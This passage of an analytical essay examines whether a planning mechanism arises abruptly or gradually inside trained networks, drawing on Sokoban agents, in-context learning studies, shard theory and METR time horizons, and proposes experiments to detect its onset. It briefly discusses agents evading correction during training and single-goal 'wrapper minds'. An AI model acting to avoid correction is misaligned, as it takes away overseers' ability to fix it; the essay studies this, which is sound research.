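The analogy shows that a planner can produce unfamiliar situations on a large scale. But technology changed human life within a few thousand years, which gave evolution little time to adapt our instincts. Training may adapt a network's heuristics much faster. Once an agent regularly visits the roof, weight updates start to improve its heuristics for roofs. The planner keeps its advantage only if it finds new situations faster than training adapts the heuristics to the old ones.

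Human brains also provide little evidence that a planner rewrites older mechanisms. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), newer brain circuits rarely replace older controllers outright, and mostly adjust and coordinate them. A planner in a trained network would also have difficulty rewriting the network's heuristics, because lasting changes to them have to come from the training algorithm.

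The feedback loop also requires an agent that can choose its situations. A Sokoban agent chooses which positions it reaches within levels chosen by the researchers. A language model learning to predict text has no such choice, because its developers have already chosen the text. If planning takes over in such a model, it must do so without this feedback.

### A simple model of the takeover

An invented model makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose every decision comes either from the planner or from the heuristics. Let w be the planner's share of decisions, and A its average advantage over the heuristics after subtracting the cost of planning. Training changes the share at the rate

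dw/dt = w(1 − w) · A

Biologists use an equation of this form to model two types competing within a population. The factor w(1 − w) makes the change slow when either component already determines nearly all the decisions.

If A is constant and positive, the planner always takes over. The ratio w/(1 − w) grows exponentially, and it has to increase by a factor of 9,801 for the share to rise from 1% to 99%. This takes

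ln(9,801) / A ≈ 9.2 / A

units of time. An advantage of 0.1 gives 92 units, and an advantage of 0.01 gives 920. If A is constant and negative, the planner's share shrinks towards zero.

To include Ruthenis's feedback, we can make the advantage depend on the share:

A = −0.1 + 0.5w

The −0.1 is the net disadvantage of planning in familiar situations, where heuristics do about as well and are faster. The 0.5w is the gain from planning in unfamiliar situations, which the planner leads the agent into more often as its share, w, grows. The advantage is zero at w = 0.2, so planning dies out below that share and takes over above it.

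| Planner's share at the start | What happens | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Falls to 1% | 31 |
| 19% | Falls to 1% | 66 |
| 21% | Rises to 99% | 50 |
| 30% | Rises to 99% | 25 |

The feedback Ruthenis describes can create a tipping point. Two networks with nearly the same share of planning, 19% and 21%, end up at opposite extremes. Feedback helps a planner that already has some influence, but a planner that starts near zero needs something else to get it past the threshold.

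Ruthenis could reply that planning only arises where it is useful, so its advantage is positive from the start. With A = 0.1 + 0.5w, for example, there is no tipping point and the planner's growth accelerates. But planning could arise because it helps in a few difficult situations, even if it wastes time in most others. In this model, the planner's growth depends on its average advantage over all decisions.

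The time scale depends on the exact rule. If a single weight controlled the share, and training adjusted that weight by ordinary gradient steps, the factor w(1 − w) would be squared. With a constant advantage, the share would then take about 216/A to rise from 1% to 99%, instead of 9.2/A. The tipping point would stay at 20%, because the advantage changes sign there under either rule.

A more serious weakness is that the model gives the planner a single share across all situations. Suppose the planner does better than the heuristics by 0.5 in 30% of decisions and worse by 0.1 in the other 70%. Its average advantage is 0.08, so in the model it takes over completely, even though it makes most decisions worse. A network that can tell the two kinds of situation apart gains 0.15 on average by using the planner only for the 30%. Training should therefore favour dividing the work between planner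 and heuristics, as long as the network can learn when to use each. Planning would take over completely only if the situations that need it came to make up nearly all of the agent's experience.

### When plans turn into habits

Planning also tends to make itself unnecessary in situations that recur. Once it has been fully amortised in such a situation, it no longer gives an advantage there but still uses computation. The shrinking planning effect on medium Sokoban levels may be an example, though there are other possible explanations.

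This counts only partly against Ruthenis, since he expects planners to train new heuristics. Someone learning to drive thinks about every gear change, and years later changes gear without thinking. Planning now makes up less of their decision-making, but it shaped the habits that replaced it. A fall in planning's share of decisions would therefore count against the claim that the planner comes to make all of them, but not against the claim that it rewrites the heuristics.

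Researchers have studied this shift from planning to habit in animals for decades. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, collected the main findings and proposed an explanation. In a typical experiment, researchers teach a hungry rat to press a lever and then enter a food dispenser for a pellet. They later make the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat plenty of it or by pairing it with illness. Then they give the rat access to the lever again but deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new about the result of pressing.

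A rat that predicts what pressing will bring should now press less, while one that presses out of habit should carry on, because its habit contains no information about which food follows. Rats press much less after moderate training but carry on pressing after extensive training.

Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods are an exception, and still respond to the change after extensive training. Entering the dispenser, the action closest to the reward, seems to be another exception, though the evidence for this is weaker.

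Brain damage can shift the balance between habit and planning in either direction. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habits, keep responding to changes in the food's value no matter how long they train. Damage to certain areas associated with planning makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to such changes. When researchers disabled another small part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that had already formed the habit, planning returned. These rats had evidently kept the ability to plan while habit controlled their lever pressing.

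### Why practice favours habit

Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain has a planning system and a habit system, and uses whichever gives the more certain estimate of an action's value. The planning system searches through a model of the task. It learns quickly because each new experience immediately affects its predictions for every action that could lead to the same place, but each step of the search introduces some error. The habit system stores a single value for each action, so it needs more experience, but it can look up that value without searching.

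Invented numbers show how this could produce both the shift and the exceptions. Let n be the number of past experiences that are still relevant and d the number of steps the planner has to search. Suppose that

- the planner's uncertainty is 1/n + 0.02d
- the habit system's uncertainty is 4/n

The planner is then more certain as long as n is below 150/d. Suppose also that only the last 100 experiences count, because the task may have changed since the earlier ones. Pressing the lever requires two steps of search, so habit takes over after 75 experiences. Entering the dispenser requires one step, so habit would take over only after 150 experiences, but at most 100 count. If the rat divides its time equally between two levers, at most 50 experiences of each count, so the planner stays in control of both.

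In this account, planning dominates early and habit later, the reverse of the order Ruthenis describes. But the two accounts agree about unfamiliar situations. Daw and colleagues predict that unexpected changes in a task should favour planning, because relevant experience becomes scarce. A planner that kept leading an animal into new situations would keep n low and so stay in control. The accounts differ mainly in how much novelty they assume.

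The shift to habit may also be less complete than it appears in the rat experiments. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a review of how actions and habits interact, points out that extensively trained rats ignore the change in the food's value only when they get no food during the test. It also describes evidence that goal-directed control can suppress habits. So an animal with a well-established habit may still adjust once it sees the results of its actions.

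The evidence from people is mixed. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (2026) reports that researchers have struggled to reproduce the link between amount of training and habit strength in humans, although one early brain-imaging study succeeded. The paper suggests that people are more likely to adjust their behaviour strategically when rewards change. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* (2019) found little shift in that balance when people trained on a two-stage choice task. Practice therefore can't be the only thing that determines whether habit replaces planning.

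Another difference is that a rat starts the task with both systems, while a network has to develop its planner during training. The rat experiments therefore show that an established planner can lose control of a familiar action, but not how much control a newly formed planner would gain.

### A flexible strategy that fades

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, offer a closer parallel because the same training algorithm produces both competing strategies. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed a network eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by another character to label. The network could either find a matching character among the eight and copy its label, which is called in-context learning, or memorise each character's label, since the labels stayed the same throughout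 training.

In-context learning resembles planning in that the network works out the answer from the present situation, whereas relying on memorised labels resembles using heuristics. It isn't planning, though, because it doesn't require the network to predict the results of any action. To tell the two strategies apart, the researchers replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random for each test. Memorised labels are useless in this test, so only in-context learning can succeed.

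The network first became good at this test and then slowly lost the ability, while its error on the training task kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the ability had peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

This weakens the assumption that training keeps the more flexible of two strategies once it has found it. In-context learning faded even though it could solve every training example and would also have worked for new labels. The researchers suspect that the network never matches two different images of the same character perfectly, so memorised labels eventually give slightly more reliable answers.

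Several changes slowed or stopped the decline. In-context learning faded more slowly when there were more kinds of character to memorise, or when the network was wider and had more room for both strategies. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline over the period tested, and the memorised labels began to fade instead. The same kind of penalty favours the general solution in grokking. Whether a planner keeps its influence could therefore depend on a training setting unrelated to how useful planning is.

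The follow-up study by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, tracked the balance between the strategies in a smaller network. This network saw two labelled characters before the one it had to label. In one test, the researchers swapped the two labels. The network scored 1 if it copied the swapped label from the context and 0 if it gave the old label from memory. The score rose to a peak early in training, then fell through 0.5 and ended at 0. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

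This curve is the closest thing to a measurement of w, although it concerns copying and memory, not planning and heuristics. The strategy that prevailed was also a mixture, because the network remembered which label belonged to which character but used that memory to choose between the two labels it was shown.

The strategies shared parts of the network. The network had two layers, and the second hardly changed when memory replaced copying. Most of the change happened in the first layer, where the same components took on a different role. A new network trained on data that required in-context learning learned very slowly. It learned quickly when given the finished second layer from the original network, even though the original network had ended up relying on memory.

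So the strategy that eventually won had helped its rival appear. A planner and the heuristics around it could be related in a similar way, particularly if planning grows out of heuristics. In that case, it may be impossible to divide the network cleanly into two competitors, although Ruthenis's story and the equation for w both assume that it can be.

The order of development mattered too. The researchers trained some networks on data that only the memory strategy could solve, then switched them to data that in-context learning could also solve. Networks switched early still developed in-context learning for a while, but those switched after the memory strategy had fully formed never did. If planning behaves similarly, a network with very good heuristics may never develop a planner, even in an environment where one could have formed earlier.

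Singh and colleagues capture these dynamics in a small model. In simplified form, training reduces

(E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α · C

where E₁ is the error of in-context learning, E₂ is the error of the memory strategy, and C is a penalty for developing the separate parts of both at once. The number α sets the strength of this competition. If μ is positive, perfect in-context learning still leaves an error of μ · E₂, so the memory strategy wins in the end even if it develops more slowly. If μ is zero, either strategy can remove the error by itself, and whichever develops faster wins permanently.

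The researchers used the model to find a way to make in-context learning last. They changed the data so that the matching character in the context was the same image as the one to be labelled, which made copying as accurate as memory. In-context learning then persisted, and in a larger network it showed no sign of declining during the period tested. By analogy, a planner that develops early could keep control if heuristics never become more accurate than it is.

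Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, reached a compatible result using a model with a gate that selects between a predictor that uses the context and one that uses memory. They identified properties of the data under which in-context learning appears and later disappears, and a full transformer behaved similarly on the same kinds of data. Their gate describes the situation better than a single share w because it lets a network use each strategy where that strategy works best.

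None of these networks could select its next input, so the experiments leave out the feedback Ruthenis relies on. They show that a flexible strategy can dominate for a while and then lose that dominance when the training situations stay the same.

### A planner that serves many motives

A planner might take part in every decision without controlling the network, as in shard theory, an account of human values by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. For example, when someone finds a friend's smile rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as the decision to meet the friend, and a shard for friendship begins to form.

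In this picture, several shards can be active at once, and each makes some plans more likely and others less likely. A shard for juice favours plans that the world model predicts will end with juice. In the platform game, one shard might use the planner to find a route to a coin, and another to find a way round the spikes. The planner could take part in nearly every decision, so w would be close to 1, but its goal would change with the context.

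Ruthenis accepts that something like this may be a real stage in an agent's development but doesn't expect it to last. In *In Defense of Wrapper Minds*, he argues that training pushes agents towards becoming "wrapper minds", in which one fixed goal directs everything else. If training is varied enough, any collection of motives that only approximates the reward will sometimes lead the agent to do badly. Weight updates correct the agent each time, so in the long run they should point it at the reward itself. Other goals use up time and resources, which also sometimes causes failure, so training should remove them.

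Several commenters on *In Defense of Wrapper Minds* disagreed with it. One objected that the argument risks becoming a tautology. If an agent ends up with a goal other than the reward, we can always say that its training wasn't varied enough, and then no result could count against the claim. The same commenter noted that an agent can avoid correction without having the reward as its goal, for instance by avoiding exploration or by pursuing the reward only as long as this serves some other purpose.

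Ruthenis then fell back on his argument that a network in a sufficiently varied environment has to generate new heuristics. He thinks the part that generates them has to rank above the existing heuristics and be able to suppress or edit them, because old heuristics may stop working in new surroundings.

The commenter agreed that such an agent needs a generator, but asked why the generator should be in charge. The shards could use it as a "temporary subroutine", store the new heuristics it produces, and then carry on as before. The structure of this argument seems right to me, because needing a planner in unfamiliar situations doesn't imply that the planner controls the agent in familiar ones.

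One of the commenter's examples also bears on the feedback loop. An agent might learn the heuristic that in a strange place it should think about how to get back to a familiar one. Its planner would then make unfamiliar situations rarer. In the simple model, this reverses the sign of the feedback, for instance to

A = 0.1 − 0.5w

The planner's share then settles at 20% from any starting point between 0 and 100%. Human planning has both increased and reduced the need for more planning. It produced cities and aircraft, but also timetables and standard road signs, which let people get through much of the day by habit.

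Ruthenis accepts that real training may stop partway, as he thinks it did in humans, so his claim is mainly about the direction of change. This makes the claim more plausible but harder to test, because any agent with many separate motives might not have finished developing.

### A planner on top of instincts

In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI that first learns the equivalent of reflexes, some of which later combine into a planning module "superimposed upon" the rest. At first the module is worse than the reflexes at most things, so the network relies on it very little. As the module improves, training should make the network rely on it more.

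Alexander agrees with Ruthenis so far. But he stresses that this may take a lot of training, and that training could end while real systems still follow their instincts in some situations. He compares this to human weakness of will, as when someone plans to eat less but finishes the bag of crisps anyway. He expects single-minded AIs eventually, but thinks AIs with weak wills may come first.

The simple model can produce this result without any special mechanism. If the planner starts out making 1% of the decisions and has a constant advantage of 0.01, it needs 920 units of time to reach 99%. If training stops after 460 units, the planner makes half of the decisions. A network could also remain divided because it has learned to use instincts where they work better, in which case more training wouldn't change much. So weakness of will at the end of training isn't enough to tell whether a takeover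 was under way.

### Measuring the planner's share

No one seems to have published a measurement of how the planner's share of decisions changes during training in a setting where the agent can choose its own situations. The erasure experiment in Sokoban was run only on the fully trained agent, and the label-swapping test doesn't involve planning.

An experiment could combine the two. At each checkpoint, researchers would erase the planned routes to see what the agent does without them. They would then look only at decisions where this action differs from the planned one, because when the actions match, they can't tell whether planning or heuristics determined the agent's choice. The planner's share would be the proportion of these decisions in which the intact agent takes the planned action. The method would work badly if planning and heuristics depended on the same parts of the network,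 because erasing the routes would then damage both.

To include the feedback, the experiment would have to let agents choose between familiar and unfamiliar rooms, while a comparison group received a fixed mixture. If Ruthenis is right, agents with a larger planning share should choose more unfamiliar rooms, and their planning share should then rise faster than the comparison group's. If planning mostly leads agents back to familiar rooms, the share should level off.

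Researchers could look for a tipping point by making two copies of a checkpoint, strengthening the planner's influence in one and weakening it in the other, and training both further. If the planner has a constant advantage, its influence should grow in both copies. If planning and heuristics settle into a stable division of work, both copies should return to it. If there is a tipping point between the two copies, the one with the stronger planner should move towards planning and the other towards heuristics.

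## Would an observer notice the onset?

In his 2022 post *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, Ruthenis writes that he isn't sure there is a discrete point at which the planning loop becomes noticeable, because heuristics conflict with planning. The heuristics outweigh the planner at first and lose influence only slowly, so the agent mostly acts as it did before. He expects no further qualitative change after that, only a planner with more working memory, more influence and a wider domain.

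This claim is about what an observer can see, and it could be true even if the planning loop formed within a few updates. Ruthenis says his list of milestones should explain how to detect each one, but admits it falls far short of that. He tentatively suggests that a network with frozen weights starting to experiment with a new object would be a sign of an earlier milestone, but he suggests no sign for the planning loop.

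Suppose the planner and the heuristics disagree in 10% of decisions, and the agent follows the planner in 10% of those. Planning then changes only 1% of the agent's actions, but in a game that takes 30 moves, about 26% of attempts would contain at least one changed move. Hardly anyone would notice this in an environment where single moves rarely matter. In Sokoban, one push can decide whether the level is solved, so even this small influence might show up in the success rate. Ruthenis expects planning to arise in the environments where small changes in action have large effects, and his reason for doubting that the onset would be noticeable is weakest there.

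### Smoke under the door

Ruthenis adds that "No-fire-alarm fully applies", referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay and quoted its warning that people who wait for a clear sign will, at best, act too late to help much.

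Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so leaving becomes acceptable. He argues that no event before the arrival of general AI will have this effect, because people will always be able to dispute what it means. Katja Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, restates this as the claim that no development will make it common knowledge that alarm is socially acceptable.

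The social part of this argument has no counterpart inside a network. Researchers can solve the problem that kept the students in their seats by agreeing beforehand on which result would count as planning.

The other half of the argument, that every sign is open to dispute, carries over better. It is always possible that strong play comes from good heuristics rather than planning, as the dispute over AlphaGo Zero's network showed. But researchers can also examine a network's activations and train it again. Yudkowsky remarks that if we had watched a thousand Earths, we might know whether a computer's victory at Go reliably comes ten years before general AI. A well-funded group could run a similar test for planning by training a thousand small Sokoban agents and finding out which early measurements predict that an agent will end up planning. So "fully applies" is too strong for small agents.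 The argument fits a frontier language model better, because its developer can't afford to train it hundreds of times and nobody has mapped most of its mechanisms.

### When the inside and the outside disagree

An abrupt change inside a network can look gradual from outside. Suppose a planning loop forms within 10,000 transitions, 30 million transitions into training. When the planner and the heuristics select different actions, the network at first follows the planner 1% of the time, and the odds that it does so double every 5 million transitions. This share rises to 4% at 40 million transitions, 14% at 50 million, 39% at 60 million and 72% at 70 million. If thinking steps help in proportion to this share, the planning effect grows smoothly over tens of millions of transitions.

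Gradual growth in the planner can also produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose that the planner's weight grows evenly from 0 to 1 over 50 million transitions, and that the planner overrides any heuristic with a lower weight. If every heuristic has a weight between 0.45 and 0.55, the agent's behaviour stays the same for the first 22.5 million transitions, and the planner comes to override all the heuristics over the next 5 million. If the heuristics' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, behaviour changes evenly over the whole 50 million. Ruthenis's picture of competing components therefore allows for a noticeable onset, and makes one likely if the heuristics are about equally strong.

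Nanda and colleagues measured a case of this second kind in their network for modular addition, where the general algorithm grew for about 8,000 epochs before accuracy on new sums jumped.

### What a measurement can resolve

In the study by Bush and colleagues, any change that fell between two neighbouring checkpoints would have taken at most 0.4% of the training run, so it counts as abrupt. Whether it took ten updates or 3,000 can't be determined from their data.

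Chance also limits what they could see. If an agent solves a share s of N independent levels, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in that share, is

√( s(1 − s) / N )

With 1,000 levels and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. For the difference between two rates measured on separate sets of 1,000 levels, it is about 2.2 points. A planning effect of 5 points would be only a little more than two standard errors from zero.

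It is much better to test the same levels with and without thinking steps. The agent solves or fails most levels either way, so the only uncertainty comes from the levels where the result changes. If thinking turns a share b of all levels from failure to success and a share c from success to failure, the planning effect is b − c, with a standard error of

√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / N )

If b is 6% and c is 1%, the effect is 5 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. Researchers using two separate sets of levels would need about 7,400 levels in each to get the same standard error.

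Pairing also helps distinguish a step from a short slope. If the effect rises from 0 to 5 points over two checkpoint intervals, the middle checkpoint is at 2.5 points. That is about three standard errors from both the old and new values with paired levels, but only about one with separate sets, which is too few to tell the slope from a step.

These formulas assume the levels are independent, which they often aren't. The 200 levels that Bush and colleagues built with a tempting first push come from only 25 designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions. If the network treated all eight alike, the standard error for a rate near 50% would be 10 points instead of 3.5. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their interventions on box movements at 24,000 points and reported a 95% confidence range of about ±2 percentage points. Independent points would have given about ±0.6. The range was presumably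 wider because many of the points came from the same levels.

To estimate when an observer would notice the invented loop that formed at 30 million transitions, we assume that thinking steps would add 10 percentage points to the success rate if the planner always prevailed. For simplicity, we also hold the standard errors fixed.

| Test at each checkpoint | Standard error (points) | Effect exceeds two standard errors at |
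|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of 1,000 levels | 2.2 | 62 million |
| Same 1,000 levels both ways | 0.8 | 51 million |
| Same 50,000 levels both ways | 0.12 | 36 million |

The third test is feasible, since Taufeeque and colleagues had 50,000 medium levels for evaluation. The point in training at which planning becomes noticeable therefore varies by 26 million transitions depending only on the test used. Even without any effect, about one checkpoint in 44 will give a reading more than two standard errors above zero, so observers should wait for several high readings in a row to avoid false alarms.

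An intervention could reveal the loop sooner than any of these tests. If researchers amplified the planner's output at the first checkpoint after 30 million transitions, the agent should start to follow its plans. Hanna and Ameisen's fivefold boost similarly exposed a mechanism in language models that still often wrote the wrong article.

### A study that could settle it

Sokoban is the best place for a decisive study because researchers already know the circuit in the fully trained network. The published results on training each follow one main network, so the study would need many runs from different random starting points. If 20 runs all showed the same kind of onset, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such runs would differ.

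Each run could last 200 million steps, by which point the planning effect had stopped growing in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained. The 20 runs together would take about twice as many steps as that group's single long run. The researchers could save a checkpoint every 100,000 steps for the first 100 million and every million after that. A network of 1.29 million weights takes up about 5 megabytes, so all the checkpoints would fit into about 115 gigabytes. Testing the checkpoints would be more demanding than storing them, so the researchers could test every tenth early checkpoint first and then fill in the gaps wherever something changed.

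They should fix three measures before training begins, because anyone who is free to choose afterwards can probably find one measure that jumps and another that doesn't:

- For the mechanism, they insert a short stretch of route into the network's memory and count how many squares it grows with each internal pass.
- For influence, they build levels with two equally good routes, insert the one that the agent would not have taken, and count how often the agent follows it. They subtract the result for random changes of the same size.
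- For behaviour, they measure the planning effect on the same medium levels at every checkpoint, counting both the levels that thinking rescues and those that it spoils.

The first two measures require knowing how the network stores a route at that checkpoint. The researchers could trace the finished network's channels backwards through training, but the network might store early plans in a different format, so they should also train new probes.

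They would then fit a smooth curve to each measure in each run:

y(t) = A + (B − A) / (1 + e^(−(t − T)/τ))

Here A and B are the values before and after the rise, T is its midpoint and τ sets its width. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4τ and becomes a step as τ approaches zero. To compare the two models fairly, the researchers could fit both to every second checkpoint and see which better predicts the rest. They should first try this on artificial data with known steps and slopes, to check that it can distinguish the two.

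The result also needs a definition of "abrupt" that doesn't depend on when training stops. One option is the ratio

R = (t₉₀ − t₁₀) / t₉₀

where t₁₀ and t₉₀ are the times at which a measure reaches 10% and 90% of its peak. A steady climb from the first update gives R ≈ 0.89, while a jump between 30 and 31 million steps gives at most about 0.03. The two sides could agree to call an onset abrupt if R is below 0.1, gradual if it is above 0.5, and undecided in between.

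| Mechanism | Influence and behaviour | What both sides should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Gradual | Planning has no discrete starting point in this agent |
| Abrupt | Gradual | Planning starts at a definite point, but someone watching behaviour would miss it |
| Gradual | Abrupt | There is a noticeable point, but planning began before it |
| Abrupt | Abrupt, at the same time | Planning has a definite and noticeable start |

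The first result would fully support Ruthenis, who thinks planning grows step by step and doubts that an observer would notice its onset. The second would support only his doubt, and the third only his view that planning grows step by step. The fourth would count against both.

Ruthenis could object that heuristics have too little chance to dominate in ordinary Sokoban training, since planning appeared so early. The study should therefore include a second set of runs in which greedy pushing solves, say, 90% of the levels, so that heuristics have time to grow strong before planning becomes useful. If planning still became noticeable at a definite point in those runs, the conflict between heuristics and planning would not have hidden its onset.

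### What evaluators and developers watch in 2026

The best-known measure of how far AI agents have come is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. The researchers timed human experts on a collection of tasks, then asked how long a task a model could complete half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve for its chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. Such a curve has the form

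P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the 2025 paper. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Growth has also sped up. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

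None of this shows whether a model plans internally. The hours measure how long a person needs for the task, not how far ahead the model looks. An agent could finish a 16-hour task by taking thousands of short steps and keeping written notes. Its time horizon would also grow if it made fewer mistakes at each step. The 2025 paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

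Time horizons also don't show changes during training, because each point on the chart is a different finished model. Data on early models is also limited. For the 2026 revision, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because they would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets models use tools.

Developers have published parts of a better test. In a study of rhyming, Anthropic looked for internal plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku and changed them, but only after the model had finished training. DeepSeek described how R1-Zero's written reasoning changed during training, but not how far ahead its activations represented the text. To find the onset, a developer would have to repeat Anthropic's kind of test on the checkpoints DeepSeek used.

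Gemma 3 would be a good model to start with, because its largest finished version relies on its activations at the line break to produce the rhyme. If Google has kept the training checkpoints, it could replace those activations in each one and record how often the rhyme changes. That would show whether this piece of planning appeared quickly or gradually during training.
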